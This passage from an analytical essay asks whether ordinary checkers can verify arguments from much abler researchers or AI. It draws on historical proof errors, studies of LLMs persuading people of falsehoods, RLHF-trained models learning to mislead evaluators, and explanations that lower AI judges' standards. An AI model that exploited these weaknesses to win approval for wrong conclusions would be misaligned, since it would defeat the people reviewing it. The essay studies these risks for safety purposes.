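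In the hardest case with five neighbours, their colours run red, blue, yellow, green, blue, and a red-yellow patch connects the red neighbour to the yellow one while a red-green patch connects it to the green one. The red-yellow patch separates the first blue neighbour from the green one, so Kempe could swap blue and green around that blue neighbour, turning it green. The red-green patch separates the second blue neighbour from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow around it, turning it yellow. Together, the two swaps seem to leave blue free.

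Either swap works on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which doing both fails, as Sipka explains in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. On Heawood's map the two patches touch, with a green country in one next to a yellow country in the other. The swaps turn both countries blue, so two neighbours have the same colour.

Many capable people had missed this. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe became a Fellow of the Royal Society. East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Color Theorem* recounts that he also published two simpler versions, which corrected small errors but kept the fatal one. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that it was also wrong and also stood for eleven years.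 When Heawood's paper appeared, Kempe himself reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and said he couldn't fix it.

Sipka offers two reasons why nobody noticed the flaw in Kempe's proof. Kempe's paper is almost entirely prose, with sixteen simple diagrams that mostly illustrate definitions, and he never worked through his method on a complicated map.

A checker who tested Kempe's method by colouring a dozen maps by hand would probably have seen it succeed every time. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned the method into a computer program. The method never fails on maps with eight or fewer countries. On one nine-country map where it can fail, they tried all 362,880 ways of numbering the countries, and it failed in at most about 14 per cent of them. On Heawood's map, the failure rate in their samples ranged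 from 0.4 to 7 per cent.

Requiring reconstruction would probably have caught the mistake, but only if several people had separately written out every step. A checker has to show that the first swap hasn't broken the wall the second depends on, and no one can show this, because the first swap sometimes does break it. But Story and Kempe both reworked the argument and still missed the problem, so a single reconstruction might well have repeated it. More encouragingly, the Belgian mathematician Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the error himself in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

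The theorem turned out to be true, so Kempe's readers had accepted a bad argument for a correct conclusion, and for eleven years mathematicians did not know that they were right only by luck. Much of his method survived. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Heawood used it to prove that five colours are always enough, and how Appel and Haken built on it in 1976.

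### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own mistakes in a 2014 lecture, *Univalent Foundations*. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993 on motivic cohomology, a way of studying shapes defined by polynomial equations. He and two colleagues built their approach on that paper, partly to avoid relying on a result whose original proof had already turned out to be wrong.

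Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own work without noticing anything wrong. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky gave a series of lectures at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma as stated couldn't be saved. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every use he had made of the original, and published the correction in 2006.

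Voevodsky said the episode scared him, and he didn't think it was an accident. In his view, mathematicians rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already know are right. Checkers would also be most likely to skip such arguments in an enhanced researcher's work, because she would have an excellent reputation and her arguments would be hard.

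Reconstruction would very probably have caught this error, since Deligne exposed it by checking the argument in a way that was close to reconstruction. The seminars show that studying a paper and building on it aren't enough to catch such an error. But Deligne is one of the strongest mathematicians of his generation, and he had the author in front of him. We can't tell from this story whether a weaker checker would have done as well.

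The other mistake lasted much longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof about abstract structures called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to their main result. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson couldn't say where Voevodsky and Kapranov's proof went wrong, so nobody knew whether the error was in the proof or in the counterexample. (Debate experiments have run into the same problem.) Second, both men had strong reputations, so other mathematicians quietly stopped using the result rather than challenge them.

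If the legibility requirement had applied in 1998, people would have stopped relying on the result even without finding the fault, because nobody could have rebuilt a sound proof of a false result. Before 1998, the requirement would have worked only if checkers had refused to accept a step that satisfied both authors. Afterwards, other mathematicians had reason to be suspicious because of Simpson's counterexample, which took someone of roughly the authors' own ability to find.

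## Experiments on weaker judges facing stronger arguers

Famous mistakes like Kempe's prove that capable people sometimes accept a false argument, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, because hardly anyone records the flawed proofs that readers quickly reject. Experimenters can measure the rate by picking questions with known answers, having someone argue for a wrong answer, and counting how many judges accept it. The arguer is usually an AI model, which will argue for whichever side it is given and can talk to thousands of people.

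### When the right answer wins

The most hopeful evidence comes from puzzles. In one version of the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. Many people pick the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. According to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, about 9 per cent of people get this right alone. In groups that discuss it, the figure rises to 70 per cent in one study and 50 per cent in another.

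In 2014 the psychologists Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested whether groups do well just by following their most confident member. They gave people written arguments against their own answers to puzzles, with no hint of how confident the writer was. Many people switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. Those who had been sure of themselves were as likely to switch as those who hadn't. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve new puzzles of the same kind by themselves, so they had probably learned the reasoning and not just the answer.

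*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* explains that "truth wins" in a discussion when people share enough concepts to prove an answer right or wrong. The card puzzle meets that condition, but a forecast about superintelligence doesn't. Discussion seems to help with some less clear-cut questions too. *Thinking together* cites studies in which it improved medical diagnoses, economic forecasts and lie detection.

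People can also agree on the right answer without all of them believing it. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* used a problem about stabilising atmospheric carbon dioxide. Of the people working alone, 8 of 21 solved it, compared with 15 of 20 groups. Pairs did nearly as well as groups, with 13 of 20 agreeing on the right answer. But when the researchers then asked each member of a pair what they would have chosen themselves, 21 of the 40 gave the right answer, the same number as before the discussion. The samples are small, but the results support having checkers rebuild an argument separately.

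The participants in all of these studies were ordinary people trying to find the right answer together, and none of them faced a much more capable person defending a wrong answer.

### Reasons for believing false things

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether an AI system's wrong verdict sways people more when it comes with a bad explanation. They asked 589 Americans to rate statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each statement, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model that was already old when the paper appeared.

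A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The difference may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves less to change.

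Danry and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles. "This is true because the mayor signed a ban on all bicycles" is valid, even though the mayor signed no ban. "This is true because many cyclists ride dangerously" is invalid, since dangerous cycling doesn't imply a ban. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, enough to cancel most of the effect of giving a reason. For true headlines, validity made no reliable difference.

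People sometimes notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, even when they are reading quickly and haven't been asked to check the logic. This fits the hopeful prediction about the legibility requirement. But valid arguments that started from false premises still persuaded people. Those who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

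Newer models have a similar effect. In a study of more than 200 people, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers, especially on hard tasks.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false persuasion more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these effects could be due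 to chance. Participants rated the arguments in favour as somewhat stronger.

The truth's one advantage was that it produced large shifts more often. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

Costello and colleagues found that the standard GPT-4o persuaded people about as well when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them. They then told it to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It remained about as persuasive when it argued against them.

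Requiring the model to tell the truth removed most of the effect, which is encouraging because an honest enhanced researcher would be more like that model. Some of the effect remained even when nearly all the claims were accurate, perhaps because the model could still choose which true things to mention. The comparison also understates the risk from honest researchers. The model could usually tell which claims were false and leave them out, but a researcher who sincerely believes a false premise will state it even when told to be truthful.

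Correcting mistakes also depends on someone being able to identify them. After arguing for a conspiracy, the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, and in the first experiment people ended up 5.8 points more sceptical than when they began. Those false claims were identifiable, but if an enhanced researcher makes an honest mistake, there may be nobody who can write the rebuttal.

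### Paid persuaders

Beliefs about conspiracies are a fairly soft measure, and participants lose nothing by changing them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz that paid participants more for correct answers. The first experiment had 888 quiz takers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either one of 354 people or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned more when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

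Every question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They weren't allowed to search the web. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when partner argued for the wrong answer |
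|---|---|---|
| First quiz: nobody | 70% | 70% |
| First quiz: paid person | 78% | 62% |
| First quiz: Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Second quiz: nobody | 75% | 75% |
| Second quiz: DeepSeek | 84% | 58% |

People chose the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time on their own, 38 per cent when a person argued for it and 45 per cent when Claude did. Claude, the better persuader, misled more people, though most still chose correctly. It also helped people more when it argued for the right answer. Checkers who couldn't tell when an abler arguer was wrong would still do well to listen to one who was usually right, but she could mislead them when she was wrong.

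It isn't clear that Claude won by reasoning better. Its side of a chat averaged about 70 words, compared with 14 for people, and it used more words like "completely" and "totally", which were associated with greater compliance. Human persuaders who typed faster and expressed more certainty might have closed some of the gap.

Claude's advantage also shrank with practice. It began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, mainly when arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice 61 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 73 per cent. They seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable and adjusted. But they could notice this only on questions they already knew the answer to, and people checking an enhanced researcher's conceptual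 work may have few such questions.

### Selecting for whatever convinces people

In the experiments so far, someone told the AI which side to argue. AI companies can produce similar behaviour by accident when they train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because human raters can reward only answers that look right to them.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose two tasks whose answers a computer could check: questions about a text, and programming problems. People with relevant expertise evaluated answers a model gave before and after this kind of training. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated how often evaluators accepted wrong answers using only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

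Training made the model better at winning approval but not at the tasks, and evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers. The result is old and comes from old models, but it is one of the few that measure false acceptance directly. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, so repeated review by a panel could likewise make an honest enhanced researcher's arguments better at winning approval without making them more accurate.

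In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes an arguer persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The computing power used to train the models, a rough guide to their general ability, varied more than ten-thousandfold.

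Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Training made more difference at the top end, where two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same basic training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

The models were less accurate when specifically pushed to persuade. The most effective instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In another test, an AI system chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least twelve options. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share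 of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The number of claims the model made was what persuaded people, and the false ones don't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions averaged 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. If such a conversation lasted nine minutes, the average across the experiments, that is about one claim every 25 seconds, so nobody could have checked more than a few. Checkers can deal with this fairly easily by taking their time.

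Conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That supports having the final checkers work from a written record, as long as it is complete enough to answer their questions. The result doesn't prove that conversation misleads people more, because political opinions have no set of correct answers to check against, so the experiment couldn't be used to separate good persuasion from bad.

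### Plausible explanations and AI judges

AI companies also use models to judge other models' work, which lets researchers repeat an experiment with many judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models pictures, including medical scans and charts, each with a question about it and a proposed answer. The models rated each answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect.

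Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers on average. That rate fell by 12.7 percentage points when they saw a plain explanation, by 13.8 points when they saw the step-by-step reasoning that had originally produced the answer, and by 12.5 points when they saw deliberately persuasive arguments. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and appeals to evidence, and more rhetorical ones worked no better.

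This finding seems especially relevant to honest researchers because the wrong answers in the main set of questions were ordinary mistakes by GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. The step-by-step reasoning that led it to those answers misled judges at least as much as arguments designed to persuade. GPT-5.4 mini was about average among the 14 judges at answering these questions, so the arguer didn't need to be abler than the judges to mislead them.

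It was also one of the judges. Without an explanation, it rejected only 18 per cent of its own wrong answers, as one would expect when a checker shares the author's blind spots.

The explanations made judges more willing to accept right answers too. They rejected 23 per cent of right answers without an explanation and 13 per cent with a plain one. The difference between their rejection rates for wrong and right answers therefore hardly changed, falling from 19 percentage points to 17. Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations lowered the judges' standard for acceptance without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

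People may behave similarly. In Liu and colleagues' first quiz, Claude's greater persuasiveness led people to accept both right and wrong answers more often. By my rough calculation from the averages, most of the change was also in people's willingness to accept answers.

 

If an explanation mainly lowers a judge's standard for accepting an answer, one remedy is to raise that standard again. Instructing ten judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter overall, though one judge's rate rose by 23 percentage points and another's fell slightly. A demanding standard makes sense anyway for a decision about superintelligence, where wrongly accepting a plan is far worse than wrongly delaying one.

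The explanations persuaded judges only when they were about the answer in question. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. So the judges were responding to the content of the persuasive explanations, which was specific, relevant and wrong. More than a third of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" were accepted once they came with a plausible explanation.

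Two judges went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong Google model, rejected 61.5 per cent without explanations and 63.5 to 67.7 per cent with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28 per cent to between 34 and 39 per cent, but explanations did mislead it on a separate set of pictures. These were not the two ablest judges. Luna answered only 47 per cent of the questions correctly itself, and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most correctly, became more accepting of wrong answers, like most of the others.

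### A gap in information or in reasoning

An arguer may have an advantage over a judge because she knows facts the judge doesn't, or because she reasons better from facts they both have. Only better reasoning is an ability gap, and most of these experiments mix the two advantages or involve mainly a difference in knowledge. For example, someone who hears about a study of chemicals in rainwater can't tell by reasoning alone that the study is made up. They have to look it up, and a participant in a short online experiment probably won't.

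An information gap is easier to close, because checkers can refuse any premise they can't test. The results on false headlines and conspiracy theories therefore probably overstate how often careful checkers would be fooled the same way.

*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that gaps in knowledge and in reflective thinking leave people open to different kinds of deception. The researchers gave 602 people short AI-written arguments on subjects such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat. Eight groups each saw one deceptive strategy, a ninth saw a mixture and a tenth saw only factual arguments. People who knew little about a subject were especially easily swayed by invented or selectively chosen facts. People who did badly on a short test of reflective thinking were more vulnerable to arguments that changed the subject or framed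 it in a slanted way.

That is roughly what one would expect, since knowledge helps against false facts and careful thinking helps against misleading presentation. But the division is probably less clear-cut, because participants rated their own knowledge, and Danry and colleagues found that scoring higher on a similar test of reflection gave no protection. Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. Some found the overall story convincing even though they distrusted particular details, which is a problem for any review that checks details one at a time.

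The picture experiment comes closest to isolating an ability gap, because every judge could see the same picture as the arguer. Its results also give a first indication that false acceptance rises as judges get weaker. After a plain explanation, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by an average of 7 percentage points among the six judges that answered the most questions correctly, and by 19 points among the six that answered the fewest.

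That is weaker evidence for the pessimistic prediction than it first appears, because with explanations the two groups accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 68 per cent for the better six judges and 72 per cent for the weaker six. The weaker judges' rate rose more because without explanations they had rejected many answers, including 35 per cent of the right ones. Explanations made them more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike.

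Experiments that vary the arguer are also hard to interpret. Claude misled quiz takers more often than people did, but it also knew more trivia than most people and wrote five times as much. Larger models changed political opinions more, but the questions had no right answers, so the results don't show how often people accepted false conclusions. Together, the experiments make it likely that judges accept false conclusions more often as the arguer's overall advantage grows. They don't establish how much of the increase comes from reasoning ability, or whether it continues when the gap becomes very large.

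### From short sessions to months of checking

People checking an enhanced researcher's arguments would have much more time than anyone in these experiments. Yeo and colleagues' arguments took about a minute to read, and Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations took nine minutes. With a few months, checkers could look up every factual claim and would catch most of what fooled these participants. Extra time may help less with a slanted framing, because someone can accept one for months without noticing. Extra time also gives the researcher longer to persuade the checkers, if they are allowed to talk to her.

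The judges differ as well. Most of the human judges were paid online participants with no special knowledge of the subject, and an expert panel should do better. AI judges are harder to compare with people because they may rely more on text than a radiologist looking at the same scan would, and their tendency to accept plausible explanations could come from their training. The results from AI judges are some evidence that plausible mistakes can mislead as much as deliberate persuasion, but weaker evidence of how often human experts would accept those mistakes.

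The largest difference is that hardly any of these judges had to reconstruct an argument. They read one and gave a verdict, which is the least demanding standard a checker might have to meet. Cai and colleagues set a slightly stricter standard by telling judges to answer the question themselves before assessing the proposed answer. This increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13 per cent, about half as much as the instruction to be conservative. But the judges could answer only about half of the questions correctly, so they often compared the proposed answer with a wrong answer of their own. Unenhanced checkers might have the same difficulty with the hardest steps of an enhanced researcher's argument.

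Trouche, Sander and Mercier came closer to testing reconstruction when they gave people new puzzles after a discussion. People who had understood the right answer could often apply the same reasoning to them without help. A similar experiment for wrong answers would take people whom an abler arguer had convinced, remove the argument and ask them to rebuild it from its premises. Some would presumably find the fault, and others would reproduce it with the rest of the argument. None of the experiments here measured how many people would fall into each group.

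## What a checker's conviction is worth as evidence

Suppose an enhanced researcher's argument convinces a checker. How much more confident everyone else should become in its conclusion depends on how likely the argument was to convince him if the conclusion is true, and how likely if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Other people can account for his conviction by multiplying their previous odds on the conclusion by this ratio.

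Suppose a conclusion has a 50 per cent chance of being right before the checker reads the argument for it. An author about as able as the checker might convince him 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 10 per cent of the time when she is wrong. He is then 8 times as likely to be convinced when she is right as when she is wrong, so his conviction raises the probability to 89 per cent. A much abler author might convince him 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 70 per cent of the time when she is wrong. That ratio is only about 1.36, so his conviction raises the probability to 58 per cent, though he may feel as sure as he did in the first case.

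The numbers are made up, but the second pair is plausible. When Cai and colleagues showed AI judges a plain explanation with each answer, the judges accepted about 87 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.24.

Even odds may be too pessimistic a starting point for an enhanced researcher. If nine in ten of her conclusions are right, people should give a new one a 90 per cent chance of being right before anybody reads the argument. Convincing the checker then raises that to 92 per cent, whereas an ordinary author with the same record would get to almost 99. People who accepted her conclusion would be relying almost entirely on her record, which is the kind of trust that the legibility requirement is supposed to replace.

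A checker's doubt can be much stronger evidence than his conviction. The abler author fails to convince him 5 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent when she is wrong, so if he remains unconvinced, the probability that she is right falls from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. His doubt is such strong evidence only because nearly all her sound arguments convince him. If most of them were too hard for him to reconstruct, as in the earlier example where checkers could reconstruct only 20 per cent of sound arguments, his doubt would be weak evidence that she was wrong.

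### When several checkers agree

More checkers help if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one checker's reaction doesn't help us predict another's. We can then multiply their ratios. If the abler author convinces three independent checkers, the combined ratio is about 2.5 and the probability that her conclusion is true rises to 71 per cent. She would have to convince seven to provide as much evidence as the ordinary author does by convincing one.

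If she convinces only two of the three checkers, the probability that her argument is right drops to 23 per cent, because the third checker's doubt outweighs the others' agreement. A panel that decided by majority vote would therefore approve her argument even though it had become less likely to be right.

If the three checkers share a blind spot, so that whatever convinces one convinces them all, the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at 58 per cent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used a principle of this kind to warn laypeople against just counting the experts on each side of a dispute. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but denies that the principle is true in general. He has a point, since a colleague who defers to someone else still adds some evidence if she is good at choosing whom to defer to. That skill wouldn't help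 much here, because the checkers' job is to avoid deferring.

Even a small chance that checkers share a blind spot limits how much their agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a false conclusion has a flaw none of the checkers can see. False conclusions then win unanimous approval at least 1 per cent of the time, so a true conclusion is at most 100 times as likely to win it as a false one. Unanimous approval therefore can't raise a conclusion's probability from 50 per cent to more than about 99 per cent. Adding a hundred checkers with the same training wouldn't raise that limit, but adding one with very different training might.

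Hiring better-qualified checkers may not be enough. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on psychological research to argue that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The hopeful prediction about the legibility requirement assumes that people can recognise a good argument they could not have devised. Alignment researchers have argued about this for years, mostly with AI in mind. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed first building an AI just good enough to take over alignment research. He thought existing training methods might be enough if people could recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with the help of AI they trusted. If they can't, he added, they will also have trouble adopting human proposals. That would include proposals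 from enhanced humans.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can recognise good proposals. In a comment on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), he imagines that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would honestly tell it if its forecast of general AI in 2050 was groundless. He says that whenever Open Philanthropy runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk from AI is even smaller than they thought. He asks how training an AI on those judges' verdicts could give it better opinions than theirs, and expects the training to exploit the judges' flaws instead.

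If judges give prizes to 20 per cent of the essays that are right and 60 per cent of those that are wrong, winning a prize is evidence against an essay. The likelihood ratio is one third, so a prize lowers the probability that an essay is right from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. This contest is invented, and nobody would train an enhanced researcher on prizes alone. But the people checking her arguments would have their own opinions about AI, and if they share a mistake, they might reject her best arguments against it.

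The longest exchange on the question is in the LessWrong discussion of Leike's post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One commenter objected that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. Another replied that it depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise a great deal that they couldn't have produced, and alignment seems to be somewhere in the middle. The first commenter answered that checking is easy in those fields because researchers have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks. The second pointed out that people also find it easier to recognise a good definition than to invent one.

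### The counting argument

Someone else in the discussion guessed that, of all possible documents 10,000 bits long (a couple of paragraphs of text), perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these would work. If so, a proposal picked at random from the promising ones has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working, or about one in a million trillion trillion. The reason to expect a huge gap is that a document must meet a further complicated condition to be good rather than just look good, and each such condition rules out nearly all the remaining documents.

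A longer review would rule out more of the bad proposals. The same commenter guessed that 2²⁵⁰ would still look good to a top researcher after a day's thought, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. But with 2¹⁰⁰ proposals that would actually work, one picked at random from those that still looked good after five years would have only about one chance in a quadrillion of working.

The count seems to prove too much. One reply was that it applies equally to human authors and AIs, so it implies that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of what they write is persuasive and wrong. The person who made this reply thought that implication was "kind of true and kind of not true". The count also comes out much the same however capable the reviewer is, which suggests that it leaves out something important.

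The count of 2¹⁰⁰ good proposals among 2²⁰⁰ promising ones leaves out how authors find their proposals. Nobody picks at random from everything that would look promising. The commenter who made the count allowed for this, saying that people who honestly seek the truth reach only a tiny part of the promising proposals and that most of what they reach is right. So the count has little bearing on an honest enhanced researcher's first draft. It matters more if she keeps rewriting until reviewers approve, because approval alone can't show whether her proposal is one of the good ones.

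A better question is whether fooling the reviewers takes less effort than doing good work. The commenter who found the count unconvincing thought it obviously does when the review is short. When the review is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes, he expected good work to become easier fairly quickly. This is encouraging for a legibility requirement that gives checkers months. But it doesn't help with an honestly mistaken researcher, who isn't choosing between the two because she thinks she is already doing good work.

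### Faking a whole train of thought

Human authors may have another advantage over AI. According to one participant in the same discussion, people can watch their own thinking as they develop a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An author who is good at showing her thinking can give a well-prepared audience some of the same assurance, because a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a finished result. This may not be true of an AI, whose real thinking could be so unlike ours that it would find it easier to invent a human-looking train of thought than to follow one.

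There is good reason to ask an enhanced researcher for dated notes, abandoned drafts and failed attempts along with the polished argument. These records should make a checker's conviction stronger evidence, because they should lower the chance that a dishonest argument convinces anyone while leaving honest ones mostly unaffected. How much they help probably depends on the ability gap between researcher and checker, since someone who can plan a false argument can also invent a history for it.

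Checking the researcher's notes helps much less with honest mistakes. The notes would accurately record how she went wrong, and each entry might look as reasonable to the checkers as it did to her. The checkers might still notice where she stopped looking for objections, or that she settled on her conclusion before most of the evidence came in.

### The comparison with cryptography

One participant in the discussion cited the history of cryptography and philosophy as proof that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Formal proofs don't remove the problem, because people still need informal arguments that the formal definitions capture what they care about.

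The reply was that people can nevertheless recognise a good encryption system, or an attack on one, more easily than they can devise either. The sceptic then asked how people came to be able to do this, and suggested that learning how to check was most of the work. Before cryptographers could design AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, they had to discover the kinds of attack that a good system must resist. The sceptic guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth as much effort as that. Cryptographers still couldn't prove that AES was secure, because they didn't know every possible attack.

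Both sides seem to be right about different things. Checking a system against a list of known attacks is easier than inventing a system, but somebody has to produce the list. An enhanced researcher might be the best person to do that for alignment, but if she also wrote the proposal, the checkers would be testing it only against dangers she had thought of. Cryptographers can also try to break a system and see whether they succeed, which would be hard to do safely with a superintelligence. The sceptic considered cryptography easier than alignment and thought philosophy might be the better comparison.

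Much of this dispute is about whether checking is easier than producing, but the legibility requirement depends on the stronger claim that checking is reliable. If only one research team in a thousand could write a sound safety plan, but ordinary reviewers noticed 70 per cent of unsound ones, reviewing would be far easier than writing, and 30 per cent of unsound plans would still pass review.

Leike makes a similar distinction in the discussion of his post. He thinks people probably can't tell all good proposals from bad ones, or even guarantee that they never accept a bad one, though he isn't certain of this for the first AI systems that do useful alignment research. He is much more optimistic that people with AI assistants will be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He adds that accepting a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, since an AI can always generate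 more. An enhanced researcher would produce fewer proposals, so rejecting a good one of hers would be a greater loss.

In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people more competent than himself. One risk he mentions is that an employer may hire someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is more serious with AI, but that it calls for precautions rather than giving up the help.

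Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He wants AI to do a great deal of it first, partly to help with the conceptual research that is harder to judge. Starting enhanced researchers on the same kind of work could be a good precaution. Their record there would give some idea of how often they are right, though they might still fail at conceptual questions.

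Ordinary people could also check slightly abler ones, who would then check people abler still. Clymer sketches a version of this for AI, mainly as an illustration. A sceptical commenter on the post compared it to "IQ 60 people controlling IQ 80 people controlling IQ 100 people" and so on. Clymer replied that each level has to trust the next and doesn't control it. If each level judged the next correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of five steps would go right throughout only 59 per cent of the time, unless later levels caught earlier mistakes. The plan would also satisfy the legibility requirement only at the first step, because after that unenhanced people would be taking someone else's word.

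### Correlated mistakes without sabotage

A decision to launch a superintelligence would depend on many arguments and experiments, and somebody would have to combine them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Britain's AI Security Institute, describe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* how this could go catastrophically wrong even if nobody sabotages the work. They consider AI agents that research how to align their successors. The end product of that research is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI isn't pursuing a hidden aim.

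Researchers can't directly measure whether an AI system would do serious harm, because they would have to give a dangerous system the chance to do it. Instead, they measure things such as how it behaves in honesty tests, then judge how much the results reveal. People often make such judgements badly without noticing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in an "aether" that carried light waves. Experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually changed physicists' minds, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to a system's launch before anyone found the error.

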